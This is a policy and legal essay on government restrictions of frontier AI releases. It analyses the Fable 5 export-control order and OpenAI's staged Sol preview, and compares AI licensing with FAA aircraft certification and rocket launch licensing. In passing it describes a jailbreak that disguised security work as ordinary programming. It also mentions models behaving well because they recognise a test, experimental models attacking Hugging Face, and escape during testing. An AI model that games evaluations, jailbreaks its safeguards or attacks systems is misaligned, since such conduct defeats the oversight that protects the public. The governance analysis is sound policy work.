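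OpenAI announced the preview two days later in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which said that, at the government's request, the company was limiting access to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This is weaker than Altman's wording, since a government can know who the customers are without being able to veto them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers.

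OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It said it was cooperating because this was the strongest path to a wider release in the coming weeks. But it also gave its own safety reason for a phased release. Sol did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, but OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

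McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI appeared to expect the preview to last a couple of weeks. It lasted 13 days. CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and general access began on July 9 after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

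The measure does fairly well on the four-part test. Preventing cyberattacks is a proper aim, and limiting access while CAISI tested the model helped achieve it. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, so officials had reason to treat it as unusually capable. A staged release was milder than an outright delay, because about 20 organisations could use the model in the meantime.

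Restricting the whole family is harder to justify. OpenAI described Terra, the mid-range model, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If Terra was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5, holding it back did not make anyone safer. But OpenAI also reported strong improvements in cyber capability for all three models when they reason for longer, which may be why all three were restricted. It did not say whether officials had asked for the smaller models to be included.

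Approving customers one at a time was also more intrusive than necessary. Officials could have published criteria, such as a verified identity and responsibility for defending important networks, and let OpenAI apply them. Officials can individually approve 20 customers but not thousands, and approving customers this way lets them favour particular companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. OpenAI had not named the customers, so outsiders could not check whether the selection made sense.

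### The Fable 5 order on each side's facts

Keeping powerful hacking tools away from criminals and hostile armed forces is a proper aim, and Anthropic did not dispute that. Punishing the company would not be a proper aim, but the evidence does not establish that this was the reason for the order.

Suitability is less clear, because the order restricted users by nationality. That restriction suits the concern that foreign military intelligence would use the models. It is poorly suited to the concern about a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use the same jailbreak and a foreign spy can use an American's account.

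In practice, the rule also cut off Americans' access to the models, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Proportionality depends on a measure's expected effects as well as its wording, so the order has to be judged as a full shutdown.

The shutdown was suitable if the government's version of the facts is right, because it stopped the public from using a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities. If Anthropic's version is right, the shutdown achieved almost nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. A similar argument succeeded in Bank Mellat's case. Officials could reply that Fable 5 was different because no rival's model was as capable as Mythos, but that matters only if the jailbreak gave access to those abilities, which it probably did not on the public evidence.

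The two accounts differ most on whether compulsion was necessary. If Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, as David Sacks said, then a request had failed and officials had reason to compel it. If Anthropic instead received a 90-minute deadline and no details, as its sources said, then officials had not seriously tried anything milder, because a company cannot be expected to fix a problem nobody has described to it.

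Even if the government's account is correct, officials could have imposed milder measures. They could have ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable 5's programming help while it built a new filter, leaving people free to use the model for everything else. This would have been a heavy restriction, but Amazon's researchers had disguised security work as ordinary programming, so a narrower block might have missed it.

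Officials could also have exempted Mythos 5's vetted American partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair Fable 5's safeguards. The government made both exceptions for Mythos 5 two weeks later under the same export controls, so it could probably have included them from the start, even if those controls were the only power it could use quickly.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic told officials during Friday's calls that other models could do the same. The officials could have checked this claim before acting. If they had Amazon's prompts, running them on GPT-5.5 would have taken hours at most. Fable 5 had already been public for three days, so waiting for the result would have been a small risk even on the officials' own view of the danger.

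Whether the order struck a fair balance again depends on whose facts are right. If the jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos, as the government claims, losing Fable 5 for 18 days was reasonable, but the order still went further than necessary. If it exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic claims, almost any loss of access was excessive and the order was disproportionate. A short hold on Fable 5 alone is the easiest part of the order to defend.

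### How a restriction should end

A measure can be proportionate at first and become disproportionate as it continues. Suppose that in the worked example the developer repairs most of the weakness in the first ten days of the shutdown, which provides 0.45 of the 0.5 percentage points of protection. If the harm would be $100 billion, those ten days bring $450 million of benefit at a cost of $200 million. The last eight days bring $50 million of benefit at a cost of $160 million. The whole shutdown still has a net benefit of $140 million, but ending it after day ten would have raised that to $250 million.

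Officials therefore need to reconsider a restriction while it is in force, and two legal traditions offer different ways to make them do so. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country that lacks sufficient scientific evidence may act provisionally, but it must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission reads this to mean that a provisional measure should last until scientific knowledge improves, with no fixed time limit. British law set a deadline in Bank Mellat's case, where the Treasury's order would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved it.

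The Commission's approach is logical, because a danger doesn't disappear on a particular date. But it lets officials prolong a restriction by failing to investigate. An automatic expiry date prevents this, and a review date a few days earlier would give officials time to prepare any case for renewal.

A restriction should also end early if its purpose has been met, so the government needs to state what would meet it. Sacks's condition for Fable 5, that Anthropic patch the jailbreak, was clear. But other officials reportedly insisted on unbreakable safeguards, which would have turned a temporary restriction into a ban. According to Fortune, Lutnick gave yet another explanation when the controls ended. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which a developer can't test for.

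A useful condition specifies the test, who will run it and the pass mark. For Fable 5, the government might have required a new filter to block at least 99% of a fixed set of attempts, run by CAISI, to use the technique Amazon reported. The government would also have needed to say how soon CAISI would run the test, so that a queue did not prolong the shutdown.

The condition for lifting a restriction should address the danger that justified it. Anthropic's promises about future models may be good policy, but they did not make Fable 5 safer. If officials had kept the controls in place just to obtain those promises, that part of the restriction would have failed the suitability test. No public evidence shows whether officials did this.

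The EU's Article 93 offers a more orderly way to reach a settlement. During a formal dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lutnick, by contrast, kept the right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Acting again after a broken commitment is reasonable, but "circumstances" could include almost anything. Limiting that condition to new evidence of danger would have protected the public just as well.

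## The comparison with aircraft certification and launch licensing

Supporters of AI licensing often compare frontier models with airliners and rockets. The government must certify an aircraft's design before an airline may carry passengers in it, and a company needs a licence to launch a rocket from the United States. Both need permission even if nobody has shown that the aircraft or rocket is unsafe. Supporters argue that a frontier model might also kill people who never agreed to the risk, so its developer should need permission too.

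This argument makes a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that a company has no right to expose outsiders to a serious danger just because nobody has measured it yet. Aviation supports this, since hardly anyone thinks manufacturers should be free to sell untested airliners. The practical claim is that officials can tell which AI models are safe enough before release. Officials can judge aircraft in advance only because they have methods that work, and some of those would not work for AI.

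### How an airliner gets its certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Aero Corner's *What is an FAA Type Certificate?* lists five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post-certification.

The manufacturer first describes the aircraft to the FAA, and they settle which safety rules apply to it. The manufacturer then writes a plan for showing that the design meets each rule, and carries out the analysis and tests. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the agency checks this work in detail, inspects the prototypes and oversees flight tests. It issues the certificate after verifying that the design meets every requirement. The manufacturer and the FAA continue to watch for problems once the aircraft is in service.

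The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the rules and the plan early, so the manufacturer cannot pick whichever tests its aircraft passed, and the FAA has less room to add a new requirement at the end. Neither protection existed for Fable 5. Anthropic chose its own tests, and officials gave conflicting accounts of what the company had to fix.

Every new airliner needs certification, however safe it turns out to be. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover all frontier models, because officials don't know which ones are dangerous until somebody tests them.

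### The one-in-a-billion rule

The best-known safety rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the FAA's regulations. It requires a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that could kill a few passengers, and one in 100,000 for a failure that only reduces safety margins significantly.

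The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the strictest figure came from. Accident records suggested that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

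Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying the aircraft. It would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts instead. If two independent sensors each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight, the chance that both fail is

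10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The calculation is valid only if the engineers know both failure rates and the failures are independent. The FAA therefore adds a second requirement, that no single failure may be catastrophic. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. This rule would be demanding for AI, because a model's filter and its later monitoring would count as one layer if a user could evade both with the same disguise.

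AI developers have no comparable failure rates. Opponents of licensing can reasonably argue that a numerical limit would be meaningless if nobody can calculate whether a model meets it.

But FAA guidance describes numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, manufacturers can follow a controlled development process designed to catch errors. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA concluded that it could not determine the probabilities because evacuations vary too much, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

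An AI regulator could do the same by requiring developers to test the version they will release, keep a working way to switch it off and let outside experts attack its safeguards. These requirements would catch obvious carelessness. Meeting them would be weaker evidence that the model is safe, because AI safeguards do not have a long record of preventing harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a type certificate when two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS malfunctioned and pushed the plane's nose down.

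AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports a government inspector general's findings on the original certification. Boeing's safety analysis had not rated the risks as catastrophic, so its engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had rated the risks correctly, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out that design. Boeing also changed MCAS during development. FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who approve pilot training said they did not.

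Boeing did much of the checking of the 737 MAX itself. The FAA lets approved manufacturers authorise their own employees to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine everything. GAMA's *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* stresses that the manufacturer remains fully responsible for meeting the rules. An international panel that the FAA convened after the 737 MAX crashes concluded that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

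An AI regulator would probably have to delegate in the same way, since developers have most of the expertise and computing power. It could let them run many of the tests, but it should decide for itself how severe each danger is, because that determines which other precautions are necessary. Developers currently make this judgement. OpenAI, for example, decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have triggered extra safeguards. Developers should also tell the regulator about any later change that could affect its severity rating.

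The 737 MAX shows that certification can fail badly when the regulator relies on a manufacturer's mistaken assessment, and critics of licensing can cite it to argue that a certificate creates false confidence. But airliners remain one of the safest ways to travel, which would be surprising if certification were worthless. Pilot training, accident investigation and airlines' fear of losing customers also make flying safer, so the safety record doesn't measure the effect of certification alone.

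### Grounding an aircraft

The second 737 MAX crash happened in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. Ethiopia grounded the aircraft that day, China the next day, and the FAA on March 13, according to Fehrm (2020) in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA had first said it saw no basis for a grounding, but changed its mind when new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link between the two crashes.

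People had already died because the FAA waited for strong evidence. After the first crash, in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

After the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing had to show that the aircraft was fit to return to service, which took 20 months. Flying's *FAA approves 737 Max service* reports that airlines had to install new software, carry out maintenance and retrain their pilots. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a Senate Commerce Committee document, lists six design problems that Boeing had to correct, only three of which concerned MCAS alone.

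In reviewing Boeing's proposed fixes to the 737 MAX, the FAA drew on a board of experts from NASA, the Air Force and elsewhere who had played no part in the first certification, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Europe's regulator, EASA, carried out its own design review and set its own conditions, which it published in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Victims' families still criticised the FAA's process, but outsiders could at least examine its reasoning in the agency's summary of the review (FAA, 2020), dated November 18, the day it lifted the grounding. After the dispute over Fable 5, by contrast, the public learned of CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic.

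Before an aircraft can be certified and enter service, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Once it is in service, the regulator needs evidence of a danger to ground it. The United States had no certification system for AI models in June 2026, so Anthropic had not skipped certification when it released Fable 5, and the order against the model was closer to a grounding. The order's supporters therefore have to show that the government had found a serious danger, and cannot rely on the rule that uncertified airliners may not fly.

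The supporter could rightly reply that officials should not wait for the AI equivalent of two crashes. That supports checks before release or a short hold, but not a long hold without any finding.

### How a launch licence works

Rockets are a better comparison in one important way, because companies expect some new rockets to explode, while airlines cannot operate if their aircraft regularly crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the FAA's launch licensing rules are meant to protect the public and its property, not to make the mission succeed.

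An applicant for a launch license goes through five reviews. The FAA examines the danger to the public, consults other agencies about national security and foreign policy, reviews the cargo, assesses the effect on the environment and sets the amount of insurance the company needs. It has 180 days to decide, but it can pause that period if information is missing. The current rules, known as Part 450, took effect in 2021, and the FAA (2026) announced in March that they now cover all launch and reentry licensing.

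The safety review uses explicit limits on public risk, which eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets out as they stood in August 2026. The central measure is the expected number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Each p is the probability of a particular accident, and each c is the average number of casualties if it happens. For the public as a whole, E must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million.

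These limits allow unreliable rockets to fly if they fail in the right place. Suppose a test rocket has a 50% chance of exploding over an empty stretch of sea, where an explosion would cause an average of 0.0001 casualties:

0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005

This is half the limit. Now suppose a much more reliable rocket has a 1% chance of exploding, but its route passes over a town, where an explosion would cause an average of 0.02 casualties:

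0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

The reliable rocket is over the limit, although it fails only one-fiftieth as often.

A further rule covers accidents that are unlikely but could injure many people. To protect people in areas it does not control, the company must be able to stop or destroy a rocket that goes off course, keep the expected casualties from any foreseeable failure to 0.001 or fewer, or have a sufficient record of reliability. If it relies on the casualty limit, it must assume that the failure happens, so it can't excuse a disastrous outcome by claiming that the failure is very improbable. This approach would suit AI well, because officials know little about the probability of a catastrophe. They might still be able to limit the damage a jailbroken model could do, for example by restricting who can use it or what it can control.

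The limits do not protect the people on board the rocket, who must give informed consent instead. The same distinction applies to AI. A customer who accepts that a model may make mistakes is like a passenger, while a hospital is like the town below if an attacker uses the model to break into its computers.

Launch companies must also show that they could pay for the largest loss their flight is reasonably likely to cause, usually by buying insurance. Congress has capped the required coverage for claims by the public at $500 million, and the government may pay a further amount. A similar rule for AI would help compensate victims of moderate harms and give insurers a reason to inspect developers' precautions, but it would cover little of the loss from a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars.

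### Why the limits are hard to keep

A limit on each launch does not limit the total risk. American companies carried out 154 launches in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. If each had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected number of casualties would have been

154 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.015

or about one every 65 years. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, hopes to launch Starship, its largest rocket, as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. At the same risk per launch, the expected number would be one casualty a year, even though every launch complied with the rule. A government that approves AI models one at a time would have the same problem.

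The FAA used to limit one kind of total risk. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*, reports that no more than 6,412 aircraft a year could fly through the outer parts of the zones where launch debris might fall. This gave the agency 95% confidence that debris would not cause a fatal accident in 80 years. It removed the cap in June 2026 as launches increased. If ten times as many aircraft flew through these areas at the same risk, the confidence would fall to

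0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The main casualty limits have not changed, but an advisory committee that included launch companies has asked the FAA to consider raising them (*Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report*, 2026). The committee argued that overly strict limits hold back a valuable industry. It also pointed out that the FAA now counts risks to ships far from the launch site but has not raised the limits to account for them. FAA staff suggested that the whole industry share an annual risk budget instead, but the committee could not agree on it.

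In November 2026, the FAA proposed three narrower changes, which it has not yet adopted. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that one would clarify a casualty calculation that applicants had interpreted differently. Some calculated two figures and others one, and the FAA's guidance had not settled which was correct. A precise numerical limit can therefore still be disputed unless everyone agrees on how to do the calculation. A larger overhaul is due in 2027, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

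Congress has told the FAA's space office to promote the launch industry as well as regulate it. These duties can conflict when a safety limit slows the industry. An AI regulator that also had to help national companies win a technological race would face similar pressure to relax its standards.

### When SpaceX launched without permission

Licensing also depends on what happens when a company ignores the regulator. In December 2020, SpaceX was preparing to fly SN8, a prototype of Starship, from Texas under the rules that preceded Part 450. It asked the FAA to waive the limit on public risk for the flight. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. SN8 exploded on landing without injuring anyone.

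The FAA suspended any testing at the site that could endanger the public and required SpaceX to conduct an investigation that included a review of its safety culture. The agency did not fine SpaceX. It then approved the company's corrective measures, and the next prototype flew less than two months after SN8.

The safe outcome does not excuse SpaceX, because the company took a risk the FAA had told it not to take. It is harder to judge whether the response was strong enough. The suspension delayed an important project, which probably mattered more to SpaceX than a fine would have. In 2024, the FAA proposed penalties of $633,009 for alleged violations during two other SpaceX launches, a small amount for such a large company. But a company in a hurry may be willing to accept a delay of a few weeks.

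The licence made the violation easy to identify. SpaceX knew the limit, asked for an exception and launched after the FAA refused. Officials who accused Anthropic of recklessness could not point to a violation that clear.

Part 450 also requires launch companies to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in their safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the next flight. After a serious mishap, the company investigates under the FAA's supervision. The FAA can let flights resume before the investigation ends. It did so after a Starship exploded over the Caribbean in January 2025, and the next Starship also broke up.

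AI developers could do the same. Before releasing a new model, a developer would compare how people had used and misused the previous one with what its safety case had predicted. If the safety case had assumed that staff would catch an attack within hours, but they took days, the developer would have to fix the problem before the release.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Airliners | Rockets | Frontier models |
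|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Mostly passengers | People near the flight path, and anyone on board | Users, and outsiders anywhere |
| Failure data | Decades of flights and accidents | Few flights of each new design, but well-understood physics | Almost none for the worst harms |
| Agreed tests | Detailed standards | Agreed limits, with disputes over methods | No common standard |
| Hostile users | Mostly a matter for airport and airline security | Mostly a matter for site security | A central danger |
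| Updates | Major changes need fresh approval | One licence can cover many flights of related vehicles | Several releases a year, with changes in between |
| Copying | Each copy needs a factory | Each copy needs a factory | Anyone can copy published weights |
| Effect of grounding | Prevents further crashes | Prevents further launches | Stops access to a hosted model, but not to published weights |

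The most serious difference is that AI models face hostile users. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion figure covers only accidents. Launch calculations also concern accidents. An engineer can use physics and wind data to estimate how often debris will land on a house. Someone attacking a model looks for a prompt that works and then uses it repeatedly. A low failure rate on random requests is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a model than a low failure rate in flight is for an aircraft.

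The objection is weaker for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. Engineers can ask, as they would about a rocket, what happens if the system stops behaving as intended and whether someone can stop it in time. Unlike a rocket, though, a model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test.

Frequent updates make a slow approval process impractical. The FAA told Congress in 2024 that it took an average of 151 days to issue a launch licence. If a review that long had started on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it would have ended in November, when the model's successor was already on sale. Industry representatives complain that the real delay is longer, because the FAA requires consultations that can take years before the 180-day review period starts. FAA officials blame incomplete applications and the difficulty of applying new rules, and say that reviews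 are getting faster.

An AI regulator could reduce the delay by borrowing from launch licensing, where a single licence can cover several flights by the same family of vehicles and companies can seek early approval for parts of their application. The regulator could approve a developer's testing methods and safeguards once, then review a new model only if it went beyond agreed limits. According to the committee's report, however, such arrangements can fail in practice, and launch companies found it "essentially impossible" to get approval in stages.

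Some differences between AI models and aircraft strengthen the case for licensing. Regulators can't withdraw a model's weights after publication the way they can ground an aircraft, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to provide the accident data that models lack. Checks before release therefore matter even more for models than for aircraft.

### What supporters and opponents conclude

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour requiring developers to get approval before training frontier models, publishing their weights or offering access to them. They see the FAA's certification process as one useful model, though they acknowledge that people use AI for very different purposes. They note that Congress created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and argue that governments may not get a second chance after an AI disaster. Their main practical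 worry is that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve a large training run in advance, as they do a rocket launch, and would refuse if the developer could not show that the risks were low enough. A second check would follow before release. Approval before training would cover dangers that a check at release comes too late to prevent, such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack like the one OpenAI's experimental models made on Hugging Face. But officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They could inspect the developer's security and testing plans, but could only guess what the model would be able to do.

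The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can certify a model as safe, because safety is not a property of the model itself. The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks for it and why. A request to write a persuasive email, for example, may come from a salesperson or a fraudster, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish them.

This is a good objection to a certificate that declares a model safe without conditions. But the FAA approves an aircraft for use within stated limits, with trained pilots and regular maintenance, and it licenses a rocket to fly along a planned route. An AI regulator could approve a hosted model for particular groups of users, with particular safeguards and monitoring. It could not enforce such conditions on a model whose weights had been published.

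## Legal authority and fair procedure

Officials may lack the legal authority to restrict a model's release even if the model is too dangerous to release and the restriction is no harsher than the danger requires. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute gave him the power, so the Court did not have to decide whether the seizure was wise.

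One reason to require a statute is that there is no way to allow unlawful orders only when they are wise. If a president shuts down a careless developer without legal authority, the next president can use that precedent to shut down a critic. A statute also lets legislators decide in advance, after public debate, how much danger justifies how much loss, rather than leaving a few officials to decide alone, often in a hurry.

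Requiring officials to have legal authority before they act is hardest to defend in an emergency. If a model were about to help someone release a deadly virus, few people would want officials to wait for Congress. Officials could still ask the developer to stop, or ask a judge for an emergency order. If they had to act without authority, they could admit it and seek approval from Congress afterwards. The possibility of such an emergency is also a good reason to pass a statute in advance.

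A lawful order can still be unfair if the developer never learns which claims it has to answer. Officials who hear only one side of a technical dispute are also likely to misjudge it. In June, Anthropic's most important reply to the Amazon report was that other models could do what the report described, and the company could make that point only once it knew what the report said.

### The executive order of June 2

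*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme under which a developer could give the government access to such a model and help officials choose the trusted partners who would get it early.

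The government gets access to the model up to 30 days before those other partners do. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or any other permission requirement for releasing a model. The clause limits only that section, though a developer could reasonably conclude from it that it needed no permission. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer treated unfairly under the voluntary scheme cannot sue officials for breaking its terms.

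*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian regulator. The NSA knows much about what foreign hackers can already do, and an official needs that knowledge to judge marginal risk. But it also exploits software flaws for its own spying and is used to keeping its reasoning secret.

### The unpublished framework

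Officials presented the finished scheme to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, and the companies agreed to it. The public has not seen it. Nolan (2026) reported some of its terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The scheme reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security facilities, and even the developer's own staff have limited access to them.

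The limits on staff access could help with dangers that arise before release, such as theft or an escape during testing. But if officials review only a nearly finished model and find a serious problem, the developer will have little time to fix it before the planned launch, and both sides will be under pressure to call the problem minor.

The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, which cannot be recalled once released. These include models from Chinese companies, which a voluntary American scheme could hardly reach anyway. Some American open-weight developers are unhappy to be left out, and told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials also largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

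Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the June order classified the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on October 13. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but not for the rules of the review.

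Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and so does Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. They are right if developers take part because they fear another order like the one in June.

### Export controls on a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law governing exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. According to *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict exports and keep two lists, one of controlled items and one of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security.

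Commerce can also inform a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that they let the department skip the usual process of proposing a rule and inviting public comment. This is useful when an official learns that a suspicious shipment leaves tomorrow. But because a letter can be sent to just one company, that company can face a restriction that does not apply to a rival selling an equivalent product.

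Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic was of this kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries and a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Yet the restriction applied to foreign persons from every country, so most of the people it covered had no connection with the danger the rule addresses. The export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so on this reading the order did not cover green card holders.

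The order's legality depends mainly on whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. The "deemed export" rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only when a company releases controlled technology or source code to them. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague the blueprints of a controlled machine has clearly released technology, whereas a Fable 5 user receives answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

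The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not a release. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone trains a new model on its answers. A foreign company that asks Fable 5 millions of questions could copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model an export.

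Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answer might itself be technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer, but it supports controlling only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign access on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which depends on the disputed question of how serious the jailbreak was.

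In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights themselves, which are the technology, so the ban on foreign employees who worked directly with them has the strongest legal basis. Export law may be least useful where a restriction matters most, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already published widely, and that exemption fits downloadable weights better than a hosted service.

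When Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, its letter still treated giving organisations access to the model as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter as waiving the licence needed to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the technology to listed organisations.

### Limited review in court

An American company that objects to a regulator's decision can usually ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from this review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond the statute, but both are hard to prove. FedEx tried in the case mentioned above, arguing that Commerce held the company responsible for packages whose contents it could not know. FedEx lost, and an appeals court upheld the result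 in 2022.

Congress had understandable reasons for the exemption. Export decisions often rest on secret intelligence and affect relations with other countries, and judges know little about either. A company that could delay every decision in court might ship the goods in the meantime. These reasons are convincing for a shipment of missile parts, but weaker for an order that in practice withdrew a product from millions of Americans, most of whom had nothing to do with foreign policy.

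### Whether releasing a model is speech

A prior restraint is a government act that blocks speech or publication in advance. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. If releasing a model is speech, a rule that requires government permission before release would be very hard to defend in court.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them. They think it probably also covers text that a person produces with a model's help, as that person's own speech, but probably not the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads.

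The closest precedent is also about export controls. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that only a computer reads. Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code.

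Opponents of licensing can object that a language model differs from an encryption program because its function is to produce language. The Constitution also protects people's right to receive information, even from speakers who have no rights themselves. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it harder for Americans to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. On this view, an order against a model violates the rights of people who want to read its answers, whether or not its weights count as protected speech.

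Supporters can reply that the government is regulating what a model does, not the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is partly speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected films. This reply is strong when the danger is working exploit code, but it would fail if officials blocked a model for writing persuasive criticism of them. Even a court that accepted the reply could ask why officials did not use a narrower measure, since a shutdown aimed at one dangerous function also stops a great deal of harmless writing.

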